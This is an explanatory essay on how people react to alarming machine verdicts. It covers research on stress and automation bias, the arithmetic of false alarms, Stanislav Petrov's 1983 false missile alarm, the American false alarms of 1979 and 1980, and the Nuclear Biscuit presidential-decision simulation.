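# How alarming machine verdicts affect the people who must act on them

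## How people react when a machine reports a disaster

An alarming verdict is a machine's statement that something catastrophic is happening, has happened or soon will. Early-warning satellites produce such verdicts about missile launches, control-room instruments about reactors, bedside monitors about failing hearts and, more recently, AI systems about guns in schools and security flaws in software. The operator is the person whose job is to receive the machine's output and respond to it. Every alarm system misses some events and reports others that never happened, and the operator usually has final responsibility for safety. The operator must therefore decide whether to believe each verdict and what to do about it.

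This research comes from the psychology of stress, aviation human factors (the study of how people and equipment work together) and, more recently, trials of medical AI. Most of the experiments used something milder than a catastrophe, such as timed arithmetic or incorrect advice about a gauge or a mammogram, and many tested students. How far each result applies to a trained operator in a real emergency is a matter of judgement.

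### Shock, wear and responsibility

An alarm can affect the person who hears it in three ways, which discussions of "alarm stress" often run together.

Shock is the effect of a single catastrophic message, and even the first alarm of someone's career can cause it. It is a form of acute stress, which *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) defines as a recent, passing occurrence of a single stressor, in contrast to the ongoing difficulty of chronic stress.

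Frequent alarms can wear people down even if no single alarm is frightening. Much of this wear comes from nonactionable alarms, which are true or false alarms that call for no response. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after long exposure to many that needed no action. Intensive-care nurses are the familiar example, and some questionnaires also count the distress that the exposure causes. The cry-wolf effect, which is narrower, is a loss of belief in a warning system because its earlier warnings were false. A nurse can have alarm fatigue and still believe the monitor, since it may correctly show a dip in pulse that needs no treatment. An alarm flood happens when more alarms arrive within minutes than an operator can read and act on. It can overwhelm a newcomer who fully trusts the equipment.

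People responsible for acting on an alarm experience decision stress, the strain of having to choose quickly when the stakes are high and the information is incomplete. A Soviet officer experienced it in 1983, when he had to judge whether a satellite report of American missiles was real. A bystander who hears the same alarm also feels shock but doesn't have to decide how to respond.

The wear caused by needless alarms and the shock of a real one need different remedies. Cutting the number of needless alarms reduces the wear but not the shock. A retraction, a message that withdraws an earlier alarm, ends the need to decide, but the body's response takes longer to subside.

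### What acute stress does to thinking

*The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory* (Shields, Sazma and colleagues, 2017) describes a stress response that unfolds over about an hour, with some parts lasting longer. Within seconds, dopamine and noradrenaline surge in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and deliberate control. Over roughly 15 to 60 minutes, the body releases more cortisol, a hormone that acts directly on brain regions involved in memory and emotion. Inflammatory signals from the immune system follow later. So if an alarm is retracted after ten minutes, the cortisol of the person who received it may still be rising.

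The 2016 meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues, which pooled experiments on three mental abilities, best shows how stress affects attention. Stress impaired working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and update it, and cognitive flexibility, the capacity to switch from one rule or way of thinking to another. It had mixed effects on inhibition, the capacity to hold back a thought or a habitual action. Stressed people became worse at ignoring irrelevant information but better at stopping themselves from making an automatic response. If these results carry over to a control room, stressed operators would find it hard to look away from a flashing light and have less mental room for the other readings, but they would be no more likely to hit a button by reflex.

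The split result on inhibition is disputed. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary with the same title as the meta-analysis, objected that the reviewers had miscategorized many of the tests, so their conclusion might be misleading. Shields (2017), in *Response*, answered that the categories followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative has little support in the literature. The dispute does not affect the finding on cognitive flexibility, which probably matters most to someone facing an alarm, because an operator has to switch between explanations to consider what else could have triggered it.

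In a 2017 meta-analysis of 113 independent studies with 6,216 participants, Shields and colleagues found that stress improved or impaired memory depending on when it occurred. Stress before or during learning impaired later memory, unless the delay between stress and learning was very short and the material concerned the stressor itself, in which case memory improved. Stress just before or during recall impaired recall, more so for emotional than for neutral material. Stress soon after learning improved memory, unless it happened in a different place from the learning. An operator might therefore remember the alarm vividly but the neighbouring dials poorly, and might struggle to recall a procedure learned months earlier when it is needed.

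Other reviewers find much less effect of stress on memory. *Psychosocial stress has weaker than expected effects on episodic memory* combined 51 studies of stress from social situations and found only one effect, a small benefit when the stress came after learning and the memory test came much later. It also re-analysed earlier meta-analyses and found no significant effect of such stress. The type of stressor may explain the difference. An alarm on duty combines a physical threat to the operator or others with the fear of blame, so neither body of laboratory work matches it exactly.

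The evidence on how stressed people search for alternatives is the thinnest. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarises a meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand, which found that stress changed decisions under uncertainty only when chasing rewards and taking risks was a disadvantage. One proposed explanation is that stressed people decide unsystematically, without considering all the options. This is still a hypothesis, because the pooled studies measured people's choices rather than how they reached them. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* pooled 14 effects from 11 studies and found no consistent shift towards smaller, sooner rewards. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* lists mixed results on learning from feedback, which stress sometimes hindered and sometimes sped up.

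Stress can have different effects outside the laboratory. Military cadets in *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* did better on one test of attention after a parachute jump. The researchers suggest that the test drew on basic skills, such as searching and sequencing, which stress may harm less. Unlike most people who face an alarm, the cadets had also chosen the event and knew it was coming. Overall, the evidence supports expecting narrower and more rigid thinking after an alarm, but it gives no reason to expect panic.

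### Trusting a machine too much or too little

How people react depends on both their acute stress and their relation to the machine. Human-factors researchers have a few terms for that relation.

Compliance means acting on a machine's alarm, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. A householder who leaves the building when the smoke detector sounds is complying with it, and one who goes to bed without checking the stove is relying on it. Repeated false alarms are a reason to comply less but not to rely less, while a single missed fire is a reason to stop relying. Calibrated trust matches how often the machine is right in the situation at hand. The situation matters because a detector can be right almost all the time about ordinary conditions and still be wrong most of the times it reports a disaster.

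Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it or despite evidence against it.

The best-known measurement of both errors comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people performing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates took part, half of them with the computer aid. In eight trials of just over eight minutes each, they used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed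 a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. For most of the 100 events, the aid announced the event and the correct response. For six it gave no prompt, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate.

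The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, while students without the aid missed 0.18, or 3 percent. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one aided student followed none, and 23 percent followed all six.

People with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for people without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. The published abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events on which the aid gave no prompt. Whether the aid is worth having depends on what the twelve events are. It is worth having if they are routine button presses,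 but the average is a poor guide if one of them is a false report of an attack.

The students followed the computer without seeming to think it infallible. They estimated its reliability at about 82 percent, below the true figure of 94 percent. Those who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that the errors came more from leaving the checking to the computer than from a mistaken belief about its accuracy.

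None of these events was alarming, and the participants were students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test closer to an alarming verdict, in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Almost all of them shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The account comes from a trade journal and doesn't say how many pilots took part, so it cannot support a precise rate.

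Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions after simulator flights were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never consults contrary evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Because pilots can misremember what they saw, their own testimony may not be enough to show which kind occurred.

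The same researchers looked for remedies. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this came from a post hoc analysis, which cannot show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Skitka then tested 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Neither having a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction affected either type of error. Students explicitly taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

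According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice to pathologists, some experiments found that people depended more on automation under time pressure, and others found that they depended on it less. The effect may vary with how long it takes to check the machine's verdict.

### Experts on their own ground

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that much of the automation bias found in experiments arises because participants, such as students in a laboratory, have little reason to care whether the computer is right. Among the studies of AI-assisted analysis that they collected, nine found automation bias and four found little or none. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Another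 three gave experts a task that matched their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four that found little or no bias had also used experts on suitable tasks. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in other ways, including the difficulty of the task.

Experiments that compare novices and experts on the same task provide some evidence that wrong AI verdicts mislead novices more. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, used an index on which values above 1 mean that the AI misled clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for those with eleven or more years of clinical work. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-ray images lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and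 by 9.6 points among students.

The result hardest to reconcile with this comes from radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the least experienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Among the very experienced it fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, but they were still wrong more often than right. Because the experimenters deliberately built trust and then included many errors, these figures should not be taken as rates in ordinary practice.

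Broader reviews give mixed results on whether expertise changes how people respond to machine advice. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found eleven studies that tested this in clinicians. Experts followed AI advice less than novices did in four of them, and the other seven showed no clear relation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older human-factors work, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

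Experts can also trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) describes a pattern in which novices rely on machines too much and experts too little. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disorder of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions in 16 percent of cases and reached the wrong diagnosis.

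Expertise probably weakens automation bias when the task is familiar. But an operator may know the equipment thoroughly and have read its routine output for years without ever having seen the kind of disaster an alarm reports. The operator may then lack the familiarity that protects a clinician handling an everyday case.

### How often an alarm is true

Many operators have long experience of how often their alarms turn out to be real, and they use it in deciding whether to respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 percent of their subjects answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true. The remaining 10 percent or so answered either all of the alarms or none of them.

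Matching, or answering alarms only as often as they prove true, is usually a mistake. Suppose that three in four alarms are true and the operator has no way to tell which. An operator who answers every alarm makes the right choice 75 percent of the time. One who answers three in four at random is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because they ignore some real alarms and still answer some false ones. Matching makes sense only if the operator has further evidence about which alarms to ignore.

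The quantity that Bliss's subjects were estimating is the positive predictive value, the share of a system's alarms that are true. It depends on the quality of the detector and also on the base rate, which is how often the reported event really occurs, before any alarm is considered. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that the value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. The formula shows why:

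**PPV = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)**

Here p is the base rate, s is the share of real events the detector catches, and f is the share of uneventful checks that set off a false alarm. The numerator is the chance of a true alarm on any one check, and the denominator is the chance of any alarm, true or false.

A detector might watch for an event that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each check, catch 99 percent of such events, and give a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. In 100 million checks, it would catch about 99 of 100 real events and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be true. At one check a minute, the operator would face a false alarm about once a week and a real event about once every two years, which would be likely to wear the operator down. An operator who responded to alarms in proportion to their chance of being true would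 answer one in a hundred and, without other evidence to go on, would ignore 99 of every 100 true alarms.

An operator may still have good reason to respond to an alarm that has only a 1 percent chance of being true. Responding is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is true, multiplied by the harm a response would prevent, exceeds the chance that it is false, multiplied by the harm a needless response would cause. At 1 percent, the harm prevented must be more than 99 times the harm caused. Checking another instrument easily meets this condition in most emergencies, but an irreversible act, such as firing a weapon, may not.

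Checking a second instrument also changes the odds, provided that it gives independent confirmation, meaning evidence from a source that does not fail in the same ways as the first. If a second detector of the same quality checks each of the 10,100 alarms, it will confirm 98 of the 99 true ones and, since it gives a false alarm once in 10,000 times, about one of the 10,000 false ones. An alarm from both detectors is therefore true about 99 percent of the time. If the second detector does not raise an alarm, the chance that the event is real drops to about one in 10,000.

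A second reading helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. If it comes from the same faulty sensor, or from software with the same flaw, it repeats every false alarm along with the true ones, and the share of alarms that are true stays at 1 percent. Even a small overlap greatly reduces the benefit, such as when one in a hundred of the first detector's false alarms has a cause that also fools the second.

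| What the operator has | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent detectors that agree | 98 | about 1 | about 99% |
| A second reading with the same fault | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two detectors that share 1 in 100 false alarms | 98 | about 101 | about 49% |

With that small overlap, the two detectors are right only slightly more than half the time when they agree, but an operator who assumed they were independent would be 99 percent sure they were right.

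## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983, and a simulated one

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported an American missile launch and then four more. All five reports probably had the same cause, sunlight reflecting off clouds, so together they were hardly better evidence than the first alone. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not know the cause and had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors.

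### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov, then 44, was in command of an underground bunker at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow. The Soviet Union had a ring of ground radars that could give its leaders up to 15 minutes' warning of incoming warheads. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the country had added satellites to its command system that year, hoping to extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. The satellites watched American missile fields for the infrared light of rocket exhaust, and a computer classified what they detected. Petrov's centre had to validate any warning before forwarding it to the main early-warning command centre.

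Petrov was proud of his post. In a 2016 interview included in GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he called it "beyond my wildest dreams" and said that the fate of the country rested on the warning systems. An American attack seemed possible that autumn. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was a cover for an invasion.

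The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* reports Petrov's account of the alarm, given in an interview thirty years later. A siren howled, and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth. The message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

Petrov remembered staring at the screen for a few seconds, unable to move. He only had to pick up the phone to the top commanders, but he felt as if he were sitting on a hot frying pan. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* quotes his earlier remark to David Hoffman of the Washington Post that he and his crew were "in a state of shock" for 15 seconds. A press article in the National Security Archive's collection describes an officer shouting at him to stay calm.

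Petrov's shock quickly gave way to the stress of deciding. No rule limited how long he could think before reporting a strike, but he knew that every second he took left his leaders less time. Less than five minutes after the alert began, he judged it false. He phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

He then had to wait to find out whether he was right. When nothing had happened after 23 minutes, he knew there had been no attack, and he later recalled his relief. He told the BBC that he had never been certain and now put the odds at 50-50.

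### What he told Moscow

In the popular version of the story, Petrov kept the alarm to himself. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, writes that by his own later account he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. The BBC article also says he decided not to report the launches, but then describes his call to headquarters about a malfunction. Forden and his co-authors write that he "took no action".

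Other details show that Petrov could not have kept the alarm secret. According to Peace Magazine, an alert had already gone automatically to the headquarters of the General Staff, which directed the Soviet armed forces. Forden and his co-authors think this is possible, because Petrov recalled people there calling him for more information. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) states that Petrov recognized the alarm as false and reported his assessment to the higher command centre.

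These accounts are consistent if the computer sent the alarm and Petrov reported that he thought it was false. In that case, he withheld his confirmation, which is a smaller act than hiding an attack report from the government. But it may have been harder than staying silent, because he had to contradict the computer to officers who had probably seen its alarm.

Almost all of this comes from Petrov's memory, in interviews he gave at least 16 years after the event. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, sees no reason to doubt his account. But the pilots in Mosier's simulator study misremembered what their instruments had shown only minutes earlier, so details such as exactly how long his shock lasted deserve less confidence than the main events. A semi-official Russian history also gives a different date for the episode, July 1983, which Podvig thinks may be a mistake.

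### Why he doubted the alarm

Over the years, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. The best known is that the system reported just five missiles, whereas he understood that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack. He also knew that the system had flaws, and he spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". Chatham House, the London policy institute, attributes his intuition partly to experience of how patchy Soviet early warning was.

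He was also suspicious because the alert was so strong and clear. A target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checking before the computer would report it, and he was not sure a real signal could have passed them all under those conditions.

He also had reports from other people. Podvig writes that he checked for visual confirmation of the launch before making his call. The BBC article mentions "satellite radar operators" who told him they had registered no missiles, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists the lack of ground radar detections among his reasons.

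The protocol gave little weight to such evidence. Petrov said that the other observers were only a support service and that the duty officer had to base his decision on the computer's readouts. According to Podvig, the satellites' designers took particular pride in having computers rather than people make the assessment. In most experiments on automation bias, people neglect contrary evidence that they are free to use, but the rules at Serpukhov-15 required the operator to put the computer first.

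Petrov thought that any other officer on that shift would have raised the alarm. He said that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders, and that he was the only one with a civilian education. This is plausible, given that almost all the pilots in the engine-fire simulation that Aviation Today described shut down an engine because of one false message. But no other officer was in his position, and one man's decision cannot show how a typical operator would have behaved.

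### Five reports with one cause

Forden and his co-authors worked out the likely cause of the alarm from the positions of the satellite, the missile field and the sun that night. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. A straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have continued to the sun. If there were high clouds over the base, they could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it would have looked like rocket exhaust.

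The designers had chosen to view the missile fields at a low, grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, that angle could line up with the sun and produce far more glare than usual. The three researchers call this explanation a guess. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, presents it as fact and adds that the computer program meant to filter out such reflections failed.

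If this explanation is right, the count rose from one launch to five as different clouds reflected the light, and none of the reports independently confirmed another.

The "highest" reliability rating had the same weakness. The 28 or 29 checks may have shown that the signal closely resembled a launch, but if they all used data from the same sensor, they could not show whether the signal came from a rocket or a reflection. Such a rating measures how well the data fit the computer's criteria for a launch, so an operator who takes it as the probability that missiles are flying will trust it far too much.

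The ground radars were independent of the satellites. They detected radio echoes from warheads, so sunlight on a cloud in Montana could not trigger them, but they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon. If the satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, a missile would have been in flight for some 15 minutes before any radar could detect it. Petrov made his judgement in under five minutes, when the radars would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way.

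The fact that the radars had detected nothing became informative only later, while he was waiting. Either he gave the radars more weight than they deserved, or the accounts have merged them with the visual check, which he could make at once. A second instrument's failure to detect anything counts against an alarm only if it would have detected a real event by then.

The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup. It viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle, so at any moment at least one of the two views would be free of reflections. Operators could then check an alarm for this kind of error as soon as it came.

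The number of missiles was evidence of a different sort, and Petrov was right to use it. Suppose that one in 50 real attacks would open with so few missiles, and that half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing only five then multiplies the odds of a false alarm by 25. The argument depends on these two figures, which are invented. A planner who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership by surprise might have begun with a handful of missiles. The argument also helps only with false alarms that look unrealistic, and four years earlier the United States had had one that looked like a real attack.

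### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, reported a huge Soviet strike. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, said he was told of 2,200 missiles. By his account, as the Arms Control Association relates it, he was one minute from calling Carter to recommend immediate nuclear retaliation when he learned that the message was false.

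Petrov's main reason for doubt, that a real attack would be massive, would not have helped that day. The data came from an exercise, and exercise planners try to imitate what a real enemy would do. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did would have found the display convincing.

In June 1980, a failing computer chip put false missile counts on the displays at American command posts. In both 1979 and 1980, duty officers held conferences to compare their information and checked the raw data from the warning sensors. According to a press article held by the National Security Archive, radar and satellite reports showed that an American alarm was false.

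This check worked because the faults were in the computers that processed and passed on the warnings, while the sensors were working properly. Officers who checked the sensors directly bypassed the faults. Petrov could not do the same because the fault in his case was at the sensor. Raw data from Cosmos 1382 would have shown a real flash of infrared light from an American missile field. The right independent source to check therefore depends on where the error began, which an operator usually does not know at the time.

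The conferences also spread the decision among several people, which may have eased the strain on each of them. Having more people involved is less likely to have improved their judgement by itself, because Skitka's students made as many automation errors in pairs as alone. The American officers had a separate set of data and a procedure that required them to look at it, neither of which a partner gave the students.

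The alarms had effects before the officers had dealt with them. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 led to alert actions by American bomber and missile forces and by the emergency airborne command post. After reports of the November 1979 alarm appeared, the Soviet leadership complained to Washington of the "extreme danger" of such errors. An opponent can see some of the preparations that a false warning sets off and may mistake them for preparations to attack, a risk that hospital and factory alarms do not carry.

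Neither country has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so every attack warning from these systems has been false. Petrov's was one of many, though it seems to have been more serious than most. This record gives an operator reason to think the next alarm will probably be false too, but it is a poor guide to how likely an attack is during a crisis, when both the danger and the readiness to believe in it increase.

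### Did one man prevent a war?

According to the BBC article, Soviet protocol called for nuclear retaliation, which would have been almost certain in the climate of 1983. If so, Petrov's phone call may have saved hundreds of millions of lives.

Podvig disputes this. In a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he argues that the popular story wrongly assumes a Soviet policy of launch on warning, which means firing as soon as the warning system detects an attack. Soviet planners had considered such a policy and rejected it. Their radars could not see incoming missiles early enough, and satellites did not add enough time to make it workable. They built their forces to survive a first strike and retaliate afterwards. In his 2025 paper, Podvig describes the steps that had to come between an alarm and a launch:

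1. The alarm went up from the satellite centre. The command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces evaluated it, either before or after it reached the General Staff.
2. The General Staff validated it and set up a conference call with the political and military leadership, which probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
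3. If they agreed, they issued a preliminary command. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command connected the channels that made it possible.
4. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. Only then could the leaders order a launch, and they could still choose not to.

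In September 1983, the process would have stopped at the fourth step at the latest, because there would have been no explosions. Podvig considers it certain that someone above Petrov would have recognized the alarm as false. The radars would have helped, since they could have detected any real warheads within about 15 minutes and would have found none.

Podvig's account of the procedure is detailed and fits the known limits of Soviet radar, but the evidence for it is weak. He notes that the documentary record of Soviet incidents is "virtually nonexistent" and that most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In 2000 he and his co-authors had called the launch arrangements of that time unclear. The system could technically have supported a launch on warning alone, though the planners thought it extremely risky. A written procedure shows what leaders intended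 to do when they were calm, but the leaders of 1983 were frightened and might not have followed it.

The most credible danger was that the false alarm would lead to the preliminary command, which would have removed the physical barrier to launching at a time when Soviet leaders already feared an attack. Podvig writes that the threshold for issuing this command was "not prohibitively high" because it was not a launch order. Chatham House credits Petrov's report with defusing a situation that could have led to it. The evidence supports the claim that Petrov made an early and useful contribution to stopping a false alarm and may have prevented a dangerous rise in readiness, but not that he alone prevented a war. Podvig adds that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed to have done so.

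The procedure also helps to show why Petrov made the right choice even at odds of 50-50. Soviet forces could retaliate after an attack, so dismissing a real warning would have left the leaders less time to prepare. That was far less harmful than confirming a false warning, which could have moved them towards starting a war.

Petrov told the BBC he knew perfectly well that nobody would be able to correct his mistake if he made one. If Podvig is right, at least three levels of command could have corrected it. The strain on an operator depends on the safeguards the operator knows about and believes in, so Petrov felt almost the full strain of the decision, whether or not the outcome really depended on him.

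### What happened to him afterwards

Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely. According to RFE/RL, they praised him at first and, he said, promised him a reward that never came. They then reprimanded him over paperwork. He told the BBC that this was for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision. Forden and his co-authors report that he believed the investigators wanted to blame a person to avoid admitting that the equipment had gone into service too early.

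The army reassigned Petrov, he retired early, and he later had a nervous breakdown. He said nothing in public for ten years because he thought the system's failure was shameful for the Soviet army. When the story came out, he received several international awards but insisted that he had only done his job.

The known facts don't show whether the alarm caused his breakdown. The investigation, the reprimand and the end of his career all came in between, and any of these, or something unrelated, could have harmed him. The reprimand also matters for other operators, because when an organization reprimands someone for rejecting a false alarm, his colleagues have good reason to pass the next one up without comment.

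### The Nuclear Biscuit

Petrov and the American duty officers assessed alarms for other people to act on. In the United States, the president would have to act on a confirmed alarm, because only the president can order a nuclear launch. No American president is known to have faced that decision because of a false alarm, so Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg built a simulation, named the Nuclear Biscuit after the card that carries the president's launch codes.

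*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the US president. An alarm sounds, and a voice announces a national emergency and asks the president to follow a military officer. The president learns that missiles are on their way and must decide whether to launch American land-based missiles before the attack destroys them.

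Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, describes trying the simulation in a Washington hotel. On the desk were three sheets of paper, each with a plan for a nuclear strike. The mildest would kill at least five million people and the most extensive up to 45 million. He had less than 15 minutes, and found it hard to concentrate on the details because people were shouting at him from the screens and through his earpiece. A summary of a later interview with Weiner gives seven minutes for the decision, a figure that may exclude the opening scenes.

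Petrov could compare instruments and ask colleagues what they saw, but the player, as the simulated president, has no practical way to check the verdict. Other people have already assessed it, and it comes with warnings that it is uncertain. The player is also not a trained operator.

The researchers collected their data between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where both were visitors. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals based in Washington. In the abstract of a later seminar, the researchers describe the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. They conclude that the results cast doubt on whether any president would make the rational assessment that American nuclear policy assumes.

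Published figures for how many participants launched do not agree. One is that 90 percent of 79 participants, or about 71 people, chose to launch. Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, that two-thirds launched, often escalating the conflict, even when they had heard that the alarm might be false. Two-thirds of 79 would be about 53 people. The difference is too large to come from rounding, so the two figures must describe different groups or count different choices as a launch.

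Riles does not specify which of several groups of participants the two-thirds refers to. Besides the students and professionals in the study, many people tried the simulation at public demonstrations. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* announced its February 2020 debut before an audience of senior officials and security experts. IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* reports that members of Congress from both parties and more than 30 senior staff took part in January 2022.

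The primary record is the *Nuclear Biscuit* dataset, which Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited with an archive at the University of Michigan. It contains transcripts of participants' actions in the simulation and of their interviews afterwards. Its description lists two ethics approvals, one specifically for Washington, but doesn't give the number of participants or launches. Neither percentage can be assigned to the students or the professionals until someone counts the decisions in the transcripts for each sample. Most participants launched, but little else can be safely concluded.

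The interviews may be more useful than the percentages. Weiner told Riles that people fell back on learned language and institutional habits, and that they put protecting military assets ahead of human survival. This resembles the rigid thinking found in laboratory studies of stress, although the participants may have held these priorities before the alarm sounded. In Futurism's *Defcon Fun*, Weiner remarks that some people chose an option to bring the ordeal to an end. If so, they were responding to the strain of deciding at least as much as to the missiles. This would matter to alarm designers, because a louder and more insistent alarm would make a hasty choice more attractive.

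### Putting "do not launch" on the list

All three sheets of paper that Borger saw contained launch plans. A president can always decline to launch, but advisers who present a set of strike plans may not mention that option. In a separate survey experiment, Weiner therefore tested whether people would be more likely to decide against a launch if the list of options included "don't launch".

Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people chose not to launch when the list of options explicitly included not launching than when it offered only strikes with different death tolls. The additional refusals came from the kind of people who otherwise picked the strike with the fewest casualties. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente similarly report that when the option was absent,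 most people chose some form of retaliation, even if they were deeply uneasy about it. Neither account gives percentages, and the 2026 reading list of Slovic and his co-authors still describes the research paper on choice sets as a manuscript.

Weiner interprets the result to mean that people who wanted to refuse lacked the presence of mind in a crisis to ask for an option nobody had offered. A simpler explanation is that survey respondents normally assume they must pick one of the listed answers, so some of those who chose the smallest strike may have wanted to refuse but thought the rules did not allow it. A president would face no such rule. The experiment shows clearly that the list changes the answers, but it is weaker evidence that stress makes people forget they can refuse.

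Weiner argues that advisers should present the option of not launching with the same visual and audio support as the strike plans. This would take almost no effort, and it would help whether the president had forgotten the option or assumed that the advisers had ruled it out.

The finding also casts doubt on the launch rates in the Nuclear Biscuit. If participants saw only strike plans, as Borger did, some may have launched because of the list rather than the alarm. In a fairer test, half the participants would get a fourth sheet marked "do not launch".

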